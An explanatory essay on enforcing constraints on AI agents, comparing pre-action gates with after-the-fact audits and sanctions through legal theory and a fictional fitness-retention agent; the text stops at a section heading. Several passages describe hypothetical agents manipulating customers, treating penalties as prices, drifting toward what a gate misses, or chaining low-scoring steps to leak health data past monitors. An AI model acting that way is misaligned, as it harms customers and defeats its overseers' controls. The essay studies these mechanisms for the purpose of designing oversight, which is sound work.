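# Ex ante blocking versus ex post sanction for AI constraint violations

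## Open-textured constraints and the moments at which they can be enforced

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending messages or changing records, with little human direction at each step. A company that deploys one usually wants to rule some actions out, whatever the agent might gain by them. There are two broad ways to enforce these limits, or constraints. Ex ante blocking uses a gate, a check outside the agent that allows, refuses or holds each proposed action before it takes effect. Ex post sanction lets the action go ahead and deals with violations afterwards, through audits, complaints, rulings, compensation and penalties. Lawyers and economists have long argued over the same choice for human conduct, and most of the useful concepts come from them.

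Take a company that sells fitness subscriptions and uses an agent to keep customers from leaving. The agent writes messages, pays refunds, closes accounts and transfers data, for a total of 10,000 actions a day. The company gives it four constraints.

- It may not pay a refund above $500 without a person's approval.
- It may not manipulate customers.
- It may not treat customers in a degrading way.
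- It may not disclose a customer's health data to outsiders.

The refund limit can be applied almost mechanically. The bans on manipulation and degrading treatment require much more judgment, because sensible people can disagree about whether a message violates them. The health-data ban is fairly clear, but the company cannot undo the disclosure of a diagnosis to an outsider, whereas it can often recover a mistaken refund.

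### Open texture

"Manipulate" and "degrading" are open-textured words, which have clear cases and leave other cases to judgement. The standard illustration, from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart thought that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or people could not communicate with it at all. Around the core lies a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Nobody can deduce the answer to a penumbral case from the rule, so somebody has to decide it and take responsibility for the decision.

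Hart argued in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), that better drafting cannot remove this problem, for two connected reasons. Rule-makers do not know every combination of circumstances that will arise, and so their own aim is partly unformed. The people who banned vehicles from the park had decided that quiet mattered more than letting cars in. They had not decided whether it mattered more than children's pleasure in electric toy cars, because the question had never come up. Their aim becomes definite on that point only when a toy car arrives and someone weighs the quiet against the children's pleasure.

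Software has the same problem. A program that sorts objects into vehicles and non-vehicles always returns an answer, which hides any doubt about whether a toy car counts as a vehicle. Whoever built the program decided how to classify toy cars before seeing one, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice.

Schauer's (2008) *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* recounts how the American legal theorist Lon Fuller challenged Hart's idea of a clear core in their 1958 debate. Fuller insisted that a rule's language alone can never determine a legal outcome. The 1951 English case *Garner v Burr*, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, gives him some support. Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on his chicken coop and towed it down the road behind a tractor, though the law required any "vehicle" on the road to have pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted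 him, but the appeal court reversed their decision, partly because the law existed to protect road surfaces. Everyone involved knew English, but they disagreed about how far to follow the law's purpose when a criminal penalty was at stake.

Even the refund limit has doubtful cases. It is unclear whether a $600 credit against next year's subscription is a refund, or whether two payments of $300 on the same afternoon are one refund or two. All four constraints have such cases, but they differ in how many of the agent's daily actions are doubtful.

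Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, introduced the term "open texture" in 1945, before Hart used it, to attack the theory that a statement's meaning is the method of verifying it. His examples, which *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes at length, are stranger than Hart's. In one, the animal next door looks and purrs like a cat but then grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead, which makes it unclear whether it is a cat. Drawing on this, Shapiro and Roberts define a word as open-textured if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the word applies.

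In *Closing In on Open Texture*, Thornton (2023) argues that Hart and Waismann were writing about different phenomena, and attributes part of the confusion to the translation of Waismann's phrase *Porosität der Begriffe* ("the porosity of concepts"). On Thornton's reading, Hart's version is closer to what lawyers ordinarily discuss as vagueness in law. In *On the Open Texture of Law*, Schauer (2011) rejects the claim that law has an open texture beyond that of its language. A company writing constraints does not need to settle this dispute, because it will face both the doubtful cases that any lawyer would expect and cases that nobody imagined.

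We need to distinguish open texture from ordinary vagueness because they call for different remedies. Waismann's examples of vague words were "heap" and "pink", which people use in a fluctuating way. He held that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of "tall", which people can make precise by agreeing to call a man tall from 1.835 metres upwards. Similarly, if the company had banned "too many" messages, it could make the ban precise by setting a maximum of three a week.

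A numerical threshold cannot make "manipulation" precise. Suppose a customer has an AI assistant that reads her mail and handles her cancellations, and the retention agent's message exploits a quirk of that assistant. It is unclear whether a program can be manipulated, or whether the message manipulated the customer, who never saw it. The normal use of the word assumes that the target is a person. Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture often comes to light when an assumption behind the normal use of a word fails. "Mother" was unproblematic for as long as people could assume that the same woman produced the ovum, carried the child and reared it. Drafters cannot make a word precise enough in advance to settle such cases, because they do not know which assumption will fail.

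Deep disagreement about values is a separate difficulty, and it can arise even over a case that everybody foresaw. If a company makes a customer type "I am giving up on my goals" before she can cancel, two managers may know every fact about this requirement and still disagree about whether it degrades her. In *How to Do Things with Standards*, Waldron (2015) discusses the terms "cruel" and "excessive" and notes that some members of a society will find cruel what others find entirely appropriate, and that the person subject to the norm may be unable to tell which group will judge him. With a sharper definition, people would only disagree about the definition instead. The company needs someone with the authority to decide, and the losing side may still think the decision was wrong.

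### Rules and standards

The refund limit is a rule and the ban on manipulation is a standard. Waldron distinguishes the two by their vocabulary. A rule such as a speed limit uses precise, descriptive terms, while a standard such as a duty to take reasonable care uses evaluative ones. The people who write a rule make all the relevant value judgements, but those who write a standard leave some of them to whoever applies it.

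Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, instead distinguishes rules from standards by whether their content is settled before or after people act. A law that lists the substances nobody may release into the water supply is a rule. A law that forbids releasing "hazardous substances", and leaves a court to decide after a release which substances are hazardous, is a standard. Kaplow's version is more useful for questions of timing, and it makes the distinction a matter of degree. If the company publishes forty examples of manipulative messages alongside its ban, the ban becomes more rule-like. The same happens without a published list if everyone knows which outside guidance the company's reviewers will follow. Rules are typically more expensive to write and standards more expensive to apply, as Kaplow (1992) explains in *Rules Versus Standards*.

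A standard can be strict even if applying it takes judgement. Waldron's example is Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which categorically forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, although deciding what counts as "degrading" requires evaluation. The retention agent's ban works the same way. Applying it requires judging whether a message is degrading, but not whether the revenue justified the degradation.

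A rule can be more finely tuned than a standard. Kaplow points out that tax codes are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked to set an appropriate tax payment. Similarly, a reviewer with thirty seconds per message may draw cruder distinctions under the standard "do not manipulate" than a careful list of prohibited tactics would.

### When a norm gets its content and when someone enforces it

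Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards concerns when a norm gets its content, which is separate from when it is enforced. Both rules and standards can be enforced either before or after an act.

Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, distinguishes three moments at which the state can intervene. It can intervene before an act, as when it fences a reservoir to keep polluters out or stops a restaurant from opening until it passes an inspection. It can intervene after the act, whether or not anyone is harmed, as when a driver gets a ticket for going through a stop sign. Or it can wait until harm occurs, as tort law does. Both rules and standards can be enforced at any of these moments. Treating the last two moments as ex post gives four combinations of rule or standard with ex ante or ex post enforcement.

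| | Enforcement before the action takes effect | Enforcement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Content fixed in advance (rule)** | The payment system rejects any refund above $500 that lacks approval. | Police fine a driver for speeding. An auditor finds an unapproved $700 refund in last week's log. |
| **Content supplied at application (standard)** | A gate classifies a draft message as manipulative and refuses it. A court orders an owner to stop keeping ferocious dogs. | A court finds that a driver failed to take reasonable care. A complaints panel rules that last month's message degraded a customer. |

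People tend to overlook that an open-textured constraint can be enforced before an action takes effect. A gate that checks an agent's messages for manipulation does this, since it determines what counts as "manipulative" in a particular case after the agent has drafted the message and before the customer sees it. Licences and injunctions work similarly in law. Kaplow remarks that for them the difference between giving content early and giving it late may be moot, because a definitive decision comes before the effect either way. But he adds that a similar choice remains between stating one rule for a whole class of cases and deciding the same question repeatedly. That choice matters a great deal for an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day.

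A norm's meaning can also be specified after it is written but before it is first enforced. Hart describes in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* how a legislature may require an industry to charge a "fair rate" or run a "safe system" of work, and hold back all sanctions until an administrative body has specified what those words require of that industry. The company could do the same by having a compliance team study the agent's first month of messages, publish what counts as manipulation in a retention offer, and penalise only what happens after that. A complaints panel can similarly turn part of the standard into a rule by deciding a case and binding itself to follow the decision, which is how Kaplow describes precedent.

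### One action from proposal to remedy

A customer writes that she wants to cancel her membership because she is recovering from surgery. The agent proposes a reply saying that most members who stop at this point never regain their fitness and that her discount ends tonight.

When the agent proposes the message, the text, her account record and the agent's execution path (the steps it has taken on the task so far) already exist. The path might show whether the agent looked up any figures on members who stop. Nobody yet knows how she will take the message. The gate has to work quickly, using all or part of this material, depending on what the company gives it. It can allow the message, refuse it, or hold it for a person to examine. If it refuses, nobody learns whether the message would have misled her.

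Suppose the gate allows the message. She reads it, worries, and pays for another year. The facts that bear most directly on whether she was manipulated now exist for the first time, but only in her mind. The log records the message, the time and the renewal, but not why she renewed.

Either an audit or a complaint can lead from the log to a ruling. An auditor who samples messages can discover that no discount was ending that night, even if the customer ignored the claim. This corresponds to Shavell's intervention after the act. A complaint usually comes after harm and adds the customer's own account of how the message affected her, which the log lacks. Shavell favours giving private parties a role in enforcement where victims can identify violators with little or no effort. Manipulation fits this condition poorly, since a customer who noticed it would often not have fallen for it.

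Whoever rules on the complaint has the text, the log, her account and perhaps a hundred similar messages to compare. The reviewer also knows how things turned out, which helps in assessing the harm but not in judging what anyone could have foreseen. The company can then cancel the renewal, refund her, compensate her for the distress or change the agent, and a regulator may penalise the company. If the agent had instead sent the note about her surgery to an outside marketing firm, a cancellation and refund would be of little use, and the remedy would have to be mainly compensation.

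Later in the sequence, therefore, more is known but fewer responses are possible. According to Shavell, the best time to intervene depends on how much the authority knows about an act's danger compared with the person acting. If the authority knows less, later intervention becomes more attractive, because harm is itself evidence of danger. If it knows more, as when it has learned that an insecticide causes cancer and the user has not, earlier intervention becomes more attractive. The company is in both positions. It knows, without waiting for an injury, that leaked health data does damage, but it has no comparable knowledge that a given sentence will manipulate a given customer.

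### Two senses of "preserve"

Which method better preserves a constraint can depend on what "preserve" means. It can mean that fewer violations occur, or that the constraint keeps its meaning, so that decisions under it still serve the aim for which the company adopted it.

A rule can keep its meaning even as decisions add to it. Whoever decides whether a rule about vehicles covers a toy car adds something to the rule and improves it. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart objected to freezing the rule's meaning by picking out certain features of the plain case and treating them as necessary and sufficient in every later case, whatever else is true of it. Freezing makes the rule more predictable, but it settles future cases "in the dark".

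Suppose the company's gate refuses every message that mentions a deadline. It blocks false deadlines, but also true ones, which customers would want to know about. It still lets through a message that frightens a convalescent woman about her fitness without mentioning a deadline. After a year, the company's staff may well use "manipulative" to mean "mentions a deadline".

The two senses can also diverge in the other direction. A complaints panel might reason carefully about what manipulation is, and keep the concept clear, while thousands of customers receive manipulative messages that nobody has ruled on yet.

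Measuring the gate's miss rate, the share of violations it lets through, requires a test for what counts as a violation. If the company uses the gate's own test, the miss rate is zero by construction, however bad the test is. The figure is informative only if the people counting violations use a test that does not come from the gate.

Fixing a constraint's meaning in advance sometimes loses nothing. Hart noted that the law can use a rule against killing, rather than a standard of "due respect for human life", because very few circumstances change how people judge a killing, and the law can list them as exceptions. The ban on disclosing health data looks similar. An emergency or a court order might justify disclosure, and the company can write those exceptions down before the agent sends anything. Nobody has a comparably short list for manipulation. Waldron asks whether judges who face a standard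 should convert it into a rule or elaborate it in ways that respect the choice not to write one. At the retention company, the engineers who build the gate face that question as well as the panel that hears complaints, and the engineers have to answer it before the first message goes out.

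## The case for blocking before the act

People who favour blocking argue that forbidding an act is different from putting a price on it. When the fitness company bans the disclosure of health data, it means that there should be no disclosures, even profitable ones, not that each disclosure costs $50,000. If the company lets its agent disclose the data and then charges somebody for it, the ban has in effect become a fee. A gate avoids this because it blocks the disclosure regardless of what anyone would pay.

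### Prohibitions and prices

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described two ways to protect a right. A property rule lets the holder refuse to give up the right for any price she dislikes. A liability rule lets others take the right without asking if they pay a sum that someone else, typically a court, sets. Under a property rule, the company must ask the customer before it passes on the note about her surgery, and she can say no or demand a million dollars. Under a liability rule, the company can pass on the note and pay whatever a court thinks her loss of privacy was worth.

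Calabresi and Melamed added a category, inalienability, for rights that the holder may not sell. The ban on degrading treatment seems to fit this category, since the company would presumably not lift it for a customer who agreed to be insulted in return for a $20 discount.

A gate that refuses any transfer without the customer's recorded consent enforces a property rule directly. Compensation alone gives her only a liability rule. But legal systems mostly protect property by punishing people after the act, since nobody can prevent every theft. Calabresi and Melamed thought a thief therefore has to suffer more than the value of what he took, because otherwise anyone could turn a property rule into a liability rule by stealing. Their distinction is an argument against relying on compensation alone, but not against punishment. In Shavell's terms, a gate constrains behaviour directly and a punishment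 channels it by threat, and either could enforce a property rule.

In *Prices and Sanctions*, the legal economist Robert Cooter (1984) similarly distinguished a price, paid for doing something permitted, from a sanction, imposed for doing something forbidden. An online summary of the article, Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?*, points out that a sanction makes a person's costs jump at the line between the two. If the agent's managers had to pay $1 for every message, the fourth message in a week would cost them as much as the third. If the company instead forbade the fourth message, the third would cost them nothing and the fourth would bring the full sanction. Most people respond to such a jump by staying on the permitted side, so drawing the line correctly may matter more than setting the right sanction.

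On Cooter's view, prices make sense for activities whose best level is above zero, and sanctions for activities whose best level is always zero, such as violence. De Geest's *Irredeemable Acts Rent Seeking and the Limits of the Legal System* (2014) objects that Cooter had no theory of why the best level is zero for only some acts. Such a theory would help the retention company. The best number of persuasive messages is above zero and the best number of manipulative ones is zero, but to tell them apart the company has to know where persuasion becomes manipulation.

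People can treat a penalty as a price by multiplying it by the chance of getting caught and comparing the result with the gain. According to Living Economics, some people are tempted to do this, although most obey a reasonable standard. Formal penalties may even encourage this calculation. Brewster (2013) argues in *Pricing Compliance* that a procedure for resolving disputes can make an international obligation easier to breach, because formal remedies can displace the reputational damage a breach would otherwise bring.

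Migotti (2015), in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, denies that penalties are prices, or that the two are equivalent in practice merely because both attach costs to actions. This seems right about what a fine means, since a driver who pays a speeding fine has not bought permission to speed. It is less reassuring about a software agent built to maximise a single score, because a penalty enters that score as a number, exactly as a price would.

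### Why a larger penalty may not be enough

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, turns this worry into a small mathematical example. SARC is a proposed design for governing AI agents, and the name stands for the things its user has to specify: state, action space, reward and constraints. In the example, an agent chooses between a safe action, which earns nothing, and a risky one. The risky action earns a gain G with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε it violates a constraint and costs the agent a penalty M. The expected reward from the risky action is

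(1 − ε)G − εM,

which is positive whenever ε is below G/(G + M). An agent that maximises expected reward will then take the risk.

Suppose a renewal is worth $200 and the company deducts $10,000 from the agent's score for every customer it manipulates. The agent then sends any message whose chance of manipulating its reader is below 200/10,200, or just under 2%. A message with a 1% chance has an expected score of $198 − $100 = $98, so the agent sends it. If all 10,000 of its daily actions were messages like this, it would manipulate about 100 customers a day. Raising the penalty to $100,000 stops those messages, but the agent would still send ones with a 0.1% chance and manipulate about 10 customers a day. At $1 million, it would still send ones with a 0.01% chance and manipulate about one a day.

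These figures hold only if the company detects every violation. If it detects one in ten, the $10,000 penalty works like a $1,000 one, and the threshold rises from about 2% to about 17%.

Besanson's argument depends on fixing the penalty first and then picking a probability small enough to make it ineffective. A company that knew the smallest probability it would ever face could choose a large enough penalty. To deter a $200 gain with a 0.01% chance of violation, it would need a finite penalty of just under $2 million. Besanson therefore claims only that in some cases no finite penalty can guarantee compliance while preserving the original objective. He adds that extremely large penalties make the reward signal numerically hard to work with.

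His alternative is to set a separate limit of zero on the probability of a violation, which no gain can offset. In the example, the agent then never takes the risky action. But if the company applied this limit literally to manipulation, the agent could hardly write to anyone, since almost any persuasive message has some chance of misleading someone. To send messages at all, the company has to accept some probability above zero, and choosing that probability means weighing manipulated customers against lost renewals. The example makes a much better case for an absolute ban on disclosing health data, because the agent can bring the probability of disclosure close to zero by not sending the data.

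### How a gate works

Gates are much older than AI agents. In the early 1970s, computer scientists including James Anderson and Butler Lampson developed the idea of a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to use a protected resource such as a file. It must be impossible to tamper with or bypass, and small enough for people to analyse whether it works correctly.

The retention company would leave some accesses unchecked if it let the agent write and run code that called the mail server directly. The agent could also break the ban on disclosure if the company put it only in the prompt, the natural-language instructions that the agent reads, because the agent may misinterpret or ignore them. Besanson calls a regulatory constraint that exists only in the prompt "an aspiration". He would put the constraint in the tool, so that the payment system itself rejects the refund, or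 outside the agent's process, for instance in the rules of the network.

The company can easily analyse the refund check, which compares two numbers, but it cannot do the same for a neural network that scores messages for manipulation. A gate for an open-textured constraint therefore tends to fall short of the classical standard, even if every message passes through it.

SARC spreads enforcement over four points:

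- A pre-action gate checks an action before any tool carries it out.
- An action-time monitor watches an action in progress and can interrupt it, for example when its running cost exceeds a limit.
- A post-action auditor compares the state of affairs before and after. It cannot prevent the action it examines, but it can prevent the next one.
- An escalation router sends doubtful actions to a person and returns the decision.

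The right enforcement point depends on the kind of constraint. Hard constraints allow no violations, so they belong at the gate, or at the monitor if the action unfolds over time. Soft constraints allow violations at a declared penalty, and the monitor or the auditor can log them or slow the agent down. Escalation constraints require the agent to hand control to a person. At the retention company, the ban on disclosing health data would be hard, and the $500 refund limit would be an escalation constraint because a person can approve a larger refund. A target of three messages a week could be soft.

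Every constraint also needs a predicate, a test that takes the situation and the proposed action and returns yes or no. Besanson uses the EU AI Act's requirement of human oversight to show how a company might write one. The company first has to interpret "effective oversight" for its own business, for example as approval of large purchases. The predicate then checks whether the action creates a purchase order for €50,000 or more. If it does, the system holds the order and refuses it unless a manager approves it within ten minutes. Everything after the interpretation is mechanical. Most of the difficulty of an open-textured constraint lies in the interpretation, which Besanson leaves to lawyers, compliance officers and engineers.

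A gate must also judge the same action that later takes effect. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the check at the last point where a system can refuse an action before it affects the outside world. Each approval covers one exact action and works only once. If the recipient or the amount changes afterwards, the system has to refuse the action or judge it again. In each of 100 trials on their small test system for money transfers, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use a single approval, and exactly one succeeded. Wu and colleagues, who work at a security company, do not claim that an approval shows that the evidence is true or that the customer's wishes were understood.

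When a company uses several gates, one gate may correct an action in a way that invalidates another gate's approval. Besanson takes up this problem in *One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026). Suppose the manipulation gate approves a message, and a length filter then cuts the sentence saying that the discount lasts only a month. The shortened message may be manipulative even though the original was not, so the company has to send it through the manipulation gate again.

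Combining verdicts into a total score can turn a prohibition back into a penalty that other approvals can outweigh. Suppose three gates each give an action 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and the company lets through any action with a total of at least 2. An action that the health-data gate refuses can still get 2 points from the other gates and go through. A threshold of 2.5 would preserve every gate's veto. Besanson proves that, for weighted sums in general, an action can survive a gate's veto exactly when the other gates' weights add up to at least the threshold.

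### SARC's procurement test

Besanson tested SARC in 50 simulated runs of corporate purchasing, each with a different set of 1,000 randomly generated orders. The hard constraint required approval for orders above €50,000. The soft constraint was supposed to make the agent slow down when spending reached €475,000 within 24 hours. A third constraint required a person to review orders from first-time suppliers, about 13.5% of the total. Besanson rewarded the simulated agent for total spending to create pressure to violate the constraints.

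He compared SARC with four simpler methods: an audit after execution, a filter on the agent's text output, fixed workflow rules, and "policy-as-code", in which a general-purpose engine checks machine-readable rules. The table gives averages per run.

| Method | Large orders executed without approval | Spending-limit overages | First-time suppliers without review | Cases sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
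| Audit afterwards | 26.8 | 949.8 | 132.3 | 0 |
| Output filter | 19.4 | 947.4 | 132.7 | 0 |
| Workflow rules | 0 | 935.6 | 129.0 | 0 |
| Policy-as-code | 0 | 937.1 | 0 | 133.8 |
| SARC | 0 | 98.8 | 0 | 160.2 |

SARC let through no violations of the hard constraint, but neither did a plain if-then rule applied before execution. The result also follows almost directly from the set-up, because the gate compared each order's amount with €50,000 without ever making a mistake, and the agent had no way around it. The violations recorded by the audit had no consequences. The simulated agent did not learn from the audit, and nobody corrected the agent between orders, so the comparison is weak evidence about audits that lead to corrections or penalties.

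SARC's most striking advantage over policy-as-code is an 89.5% reduction in spending overages. This is odd evidence for blocking, because the reduction came from the post-action auditor, which slowed the agent's later spending once a completed order had crossed the limit. Besanson himself expects that policy-as-code would do similarly well if it slowed spending in the same way.

He then tested an imperfect gate. When its predicate missed 10% of violations, an average of 2.5 large orders per run went through without approval. When enforcement also failed 5% of the time, for example because the agent bypassed the gate or the monitor was unavailable, the average rose to 3.7. Both figures are far below the 26.8 under the audit, so even a fairly unreliable gate prevented most violations in this simulation.

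Besanson concludes that the remaining violations depend on enforcement errors, not on how many opportunities for violation the environment offers. But the test varied only the error rates, and judging by its results, both seem to matter. Ten per cent of 26.8 is about 2.7, close to the 2.5 he found. If the gate misses 10% of the retention agent's manipulative messages, 30 customers a day receive one when the agent drafts 300, and 300 do when it drafts 3,000.

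An open-textured constraint has no exact predicate. A program can look up an order's amount but not whether a message is manipulative, so whoever builds the gate has to use a substitute, such as a list of banned tactics or a classifier trained on examples. Besanson advises against asking a second language model at run time whether an action is acceptable, because this is slow and brings back the unpredictability the gate is meant to limit. He prefers to distil the judgement into a fixed classifier or rule. That makes the gate more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, and he accepts that a bad predicate produces a system that "complies with the wrong rule".

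Whatever its miss rate, a deployed manipulation gate would also make more troublesome errors than the simulated gate did. Every simulated order had a correct answer, but nobody has settled the correct answer for some retention messages. The simulated gate also missed violations at random, whereas an agent under pressure to win renewals may drift towards the kinds of messages that a deployed gate misses, which would raise the miss rate over time.

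For hard constraints, Besanson recommends accepting more false blocks to reduce misses. In his illustration, a false block counts as a loss of 1 unit and a missed violation as a loss of 100. The retention company should therefore accept 400 more false blocks a day if they prevent more than four violations a day, leaving aside the cost of human review. This advice is sensible, but it trades violations against lost business, which a prohibition was supposed to rule out. The company makes that trade once, when it sets the gate's threshold, and the agent cannot revisit it whenever a renewal looks valuable. This is an advantage over a penalty, though a smaller one than the contrast between prices and prohibitions suggests.

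### Violations that lie in a sequence

A gate that checks one action at a time will miss some violations. The retention agent can properly read a customer's record to learn why she is leaving, and it may also have good reasons to email an outside marketing firm. But if it emails the firm after reading the record, it may disclose her surgery. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) makes this point with a database read followed by an outside email.

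The usual controls work badly here. If the company removes the agent's permission to read records or send email, it also stops legitimate work. A filter that searches outgoing messages for medical terms would catch "knee surgery" but might miss "she'd be a good fit for your recovery programme".

Kaptein and colleagues propose judging each action in the light of the execution path. They define a policy as a function

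π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1].

Here A is the agent's identity (including its registered purpose), P is its path so far, and s\* is its proposed next action. Σ is the organisation's shared state, which records facts that no single agent's path contains, such as which agents have handled which data. The function returns the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic, so that an auditor who later enters the same inputs gets the same probability.

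One of their policies assigns a sensitivity level to each source of data. When an agent tries to send something outside the organisation, the policy calculates a score by dividing the highest sensitivity level the agent has accessed by the maximum possible level. Suppose the surgery note has a sensitivity of 8 out of 10. An email to the marketing firm scores 0 if the agent has accessed nothing sensitive, and 0.8 once it has read the note, even if the text of the email is the same. Depending on the score, the system can let the email through, pause for a person's approval or stop the task.

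The shared state matters when there are several agents. If the retention agent reads the note and asks a partnerships agent to write to the marketing firm, each may be acting within its own permissions. Only a system that observes both agents can connect the two steps.

To combine several policies, Kaptein and colleagues calculate the probability that the action violates at least one of them. If three policies each return a violation probability of 0.2, the combined probability is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. This formula treats the policies as independent, so it counts the same feature of a message three times if three policies react to it. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a large set of policies could block an action that no single policy would block, and they recommend running new policies without enforcement first to see what they would block.

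In prospective mode, the system evaluates each action before execution and can prevent violations. In retrospective mode, it evaluates the logs afterwards, so it can only detect violations and raise an alarm. Kaptein and colleagues regard prospective mode as the goal and retrospective mode as a fallback for companies that do not control the agent's environment, for instance because a supplier runs the agent and provides only logs. Even then, the company can refuse to start the agent's next task based on what it learns from the logs.

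The paper offers no experiments, and two of its authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that is developing such a system. So far, Kyvvu's scores are severity ratings rather than tested probabilities. To turn them into probabilities, somebody would have to label many execution paths as violations or non-violations. Labeling is relatively easy for health data, which the company can tag in advance. Paths could also help identify manipulation, since they might show that the agent looked up the surgery and then chose a message about losing fitness. But people would have to agree on which paths were manipulative before anyone could calibrate the score.

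Kaptein and colleagues also accept some violations for the sake of useful work. They want a company to get as much of that work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected number of violations below a ceiling, which they call a risk budget. Unlike a price, the ceiling does not allow a company that has reached it to justify another violation by pointing to the revenue.

They also assume that agents do not plan their way around the gate, an assumption they call fragile. An agent that remembered its past scores could learn to take a series of steps that each scored low but together produced a forbidden result. The gate could simulate the agent's likely next steps before allowing the current one, but this would probably need a model whose predictions vary from run to run, which would make it hard to keep the policy deterministic.

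## The case for judging after the act

Most of the case for judging after the act rests on being able to find out what a message did. A gate must block or allow the message before anyone has read it. Supporters also argue that deciding only the cases that come up takes less work, and that a power to refuse in advance is easier to misuse than a power to punish.

### What a later judge can find out

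If the convalescent customer complains about the message, a panel can spend an afternoon on the case, whereas the gate has only a fraction of a second. The panel can ask her what she took the message to mean and whether she would have renewed anyway, and ask the company for the source of the claim that most members never regain their fitness. It can also check how many people renewed after similar messages and then cancelled within a week, which would suggest that they regretted it.

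The company could get some of these advantages without waiting for harm. It could hold a doubtful message for a day, or ask volunteers to read the agent's usual messages before any customer gets one. But it can't learn how a message affects a particular customer without sending it. That effect matters a great deal when judging whether the message is manipulative, but is irrelevant to whether the agent exceeded the refund limit.

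Kaplow doubts that waiting is a good way to learn. He notes that courts often leave a known question open for years and then settle it with little more information than they had at the start. A tribunal that waits for a case gets only one data point, while a study could collect many. The retention company could easily run such a study by trying two wordings on thousands of customers. But if it uses real customers, some will receive the manipulative wording before the company learns that it is manipulative.

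A panel that rules on $200 renewals will also not use all the information available to it. As Kaplow points out, nobody commissions many expert studies for a small negligence dispute.

### The cost of working things out in advance

Kaplow's best-known argument, in *Rules Versus Standards*, rests on the fact that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply. Lawmakers do the work of writing a rule only once, but it includes deciding how to treat kinds of cases that never come up. With a standard, people have to work out what it requires in each case.

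Rules therefore cost less when similar cases recur often, and standards cost less when behaviour varies so much that each kind of case is rare. Kaplow's examples concern chemical disposal. Thousands of dry cleaners use the same fluids, so it makes sense for the government to study those fluids once and publish a rule. If hardly anyone uses a substance, the government might pay for a study that nobody ever needs.

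We can write the comparison as an inequality. Let F be the extra cost of working out a rule for one kind of case, and n the number of times that kind of case arises. Let s and r be the average cost of each case under the standard and under the rule, including the cost of mistakes. The rule is cheaper when

n > F/(s − r).

Suppose the company would have to spend $20,000 to write a rule for what its agent may say about expiring discounts. Each such message costs $5 under the standard and $1 under the rule. The rule then pays for itself after 5,000 messages, which takes five days if the agent mentions discounts 1,000 times a day. A rule about customers who are recovering from surgery in the week their membership expires might cost as much to write. If there are five such customers a year, that rule would take a thousand years to pay for itself.

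A high n favors rules, but n counts cases of one kind, and an agent's 10,000 actions a day can include many kinds. Kaplow makes a similar point about negligence, where disputes are common but some arise from situations that nobody was likely to foresee. The agent's refunds are nearly all alike. Its messages may vary more than those of a human sales team working from a dozen templates, because it can write a new one for each customer. If 99% of its actions are of familiar kinds, rules can cover those, but that leaves 100 unfamiliar ones a day.

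Agents also make it cheaper to interpret a standard, since a language model can read the company's guidance before every message at little expense. This lowers s and weakens the case for rules, but only if the model interprets the guidance well enough that its mistakes don't keep s high.

The cost argument also applies to enforcement, because a gate that applies a standard has to apply it to every action. If a careful ruling costs $50, ruling on all 10,000 actions would cost $500,000 a day, while a panel that rules on 20 complaints would cost $1,000. A gate therefore has to use a cheaper form of judgement than a panel does. But the panel saves money only by leaving the other 9,980 actions unexamined, and some of those may be violations.

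One more reason Kaplow mentions for leaving some content open is that tax is easier to evade when people know exactly where the line is. An agent might get around a gate in the same way. But uncertainty can make honest people too careful, as when doctors order unnecessary tests for fear of a lawsuit.

### Prior restraint

American law makes it especially hard for the government to block speech in advance. Lawyers call this prior restraint, as opposed to subsequent punishment. Emerson, in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955), accepted that the threat of punishment can also keep people silent, but thought the two could affect free expression quite differently. According to a free-speech lesson hosted by UC Irvine, there is no fundamental difference, because a law threatening ten years in jail for publishing something will stop many people from publishing it.

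The U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) shows why the procedure can still matter. Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland admitted that the board would have licensed the film, but convicted him for not submitting it. The Court reversed the conviction.

The Court reasoned that because "the censor's business is to censor", a censor may care less about free expression than an independent court would. Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case, but there were only three, and exhibitors presumably challenged the bans they expected to overturn. These cases therefore do not show how often the board was wrong overall.

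Delay was the other worry. In the one reported case with a known timetable, the exhibitor waited four months for a first judgment and six for a final ruling in its favor. Many exhibitors would have too little at stake in a single film to challenge a ban, and a distributor could show the film in another state instead. A censor's mistake could therefore go uncorrected.

The Court did not forbid states to demand films in advance. It required three safeguards:

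- The censor has to prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- Within a short, specified period, the censor must either license the film or go to court, and any restraint before the court decides must be as brief as possible.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

The Court pointed to a New York procedure for obscene books as a model. It provided for a hearing within a day of the parties stating their cases and a decision within two days of the hearing. Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, would have banned film censorship altogether. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*, all but one of the states still censoring films stopped within two years. Maryland added the safeguards to its law and continued censoring films until 1981.

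So *Freedman* supports an independent judge who hears both sides and decides quickly, rather than a general preference for judging afterwards. A complaints panel run by the company's own sales managers would judge after the act but lack that independence.

### When software is the one restrained

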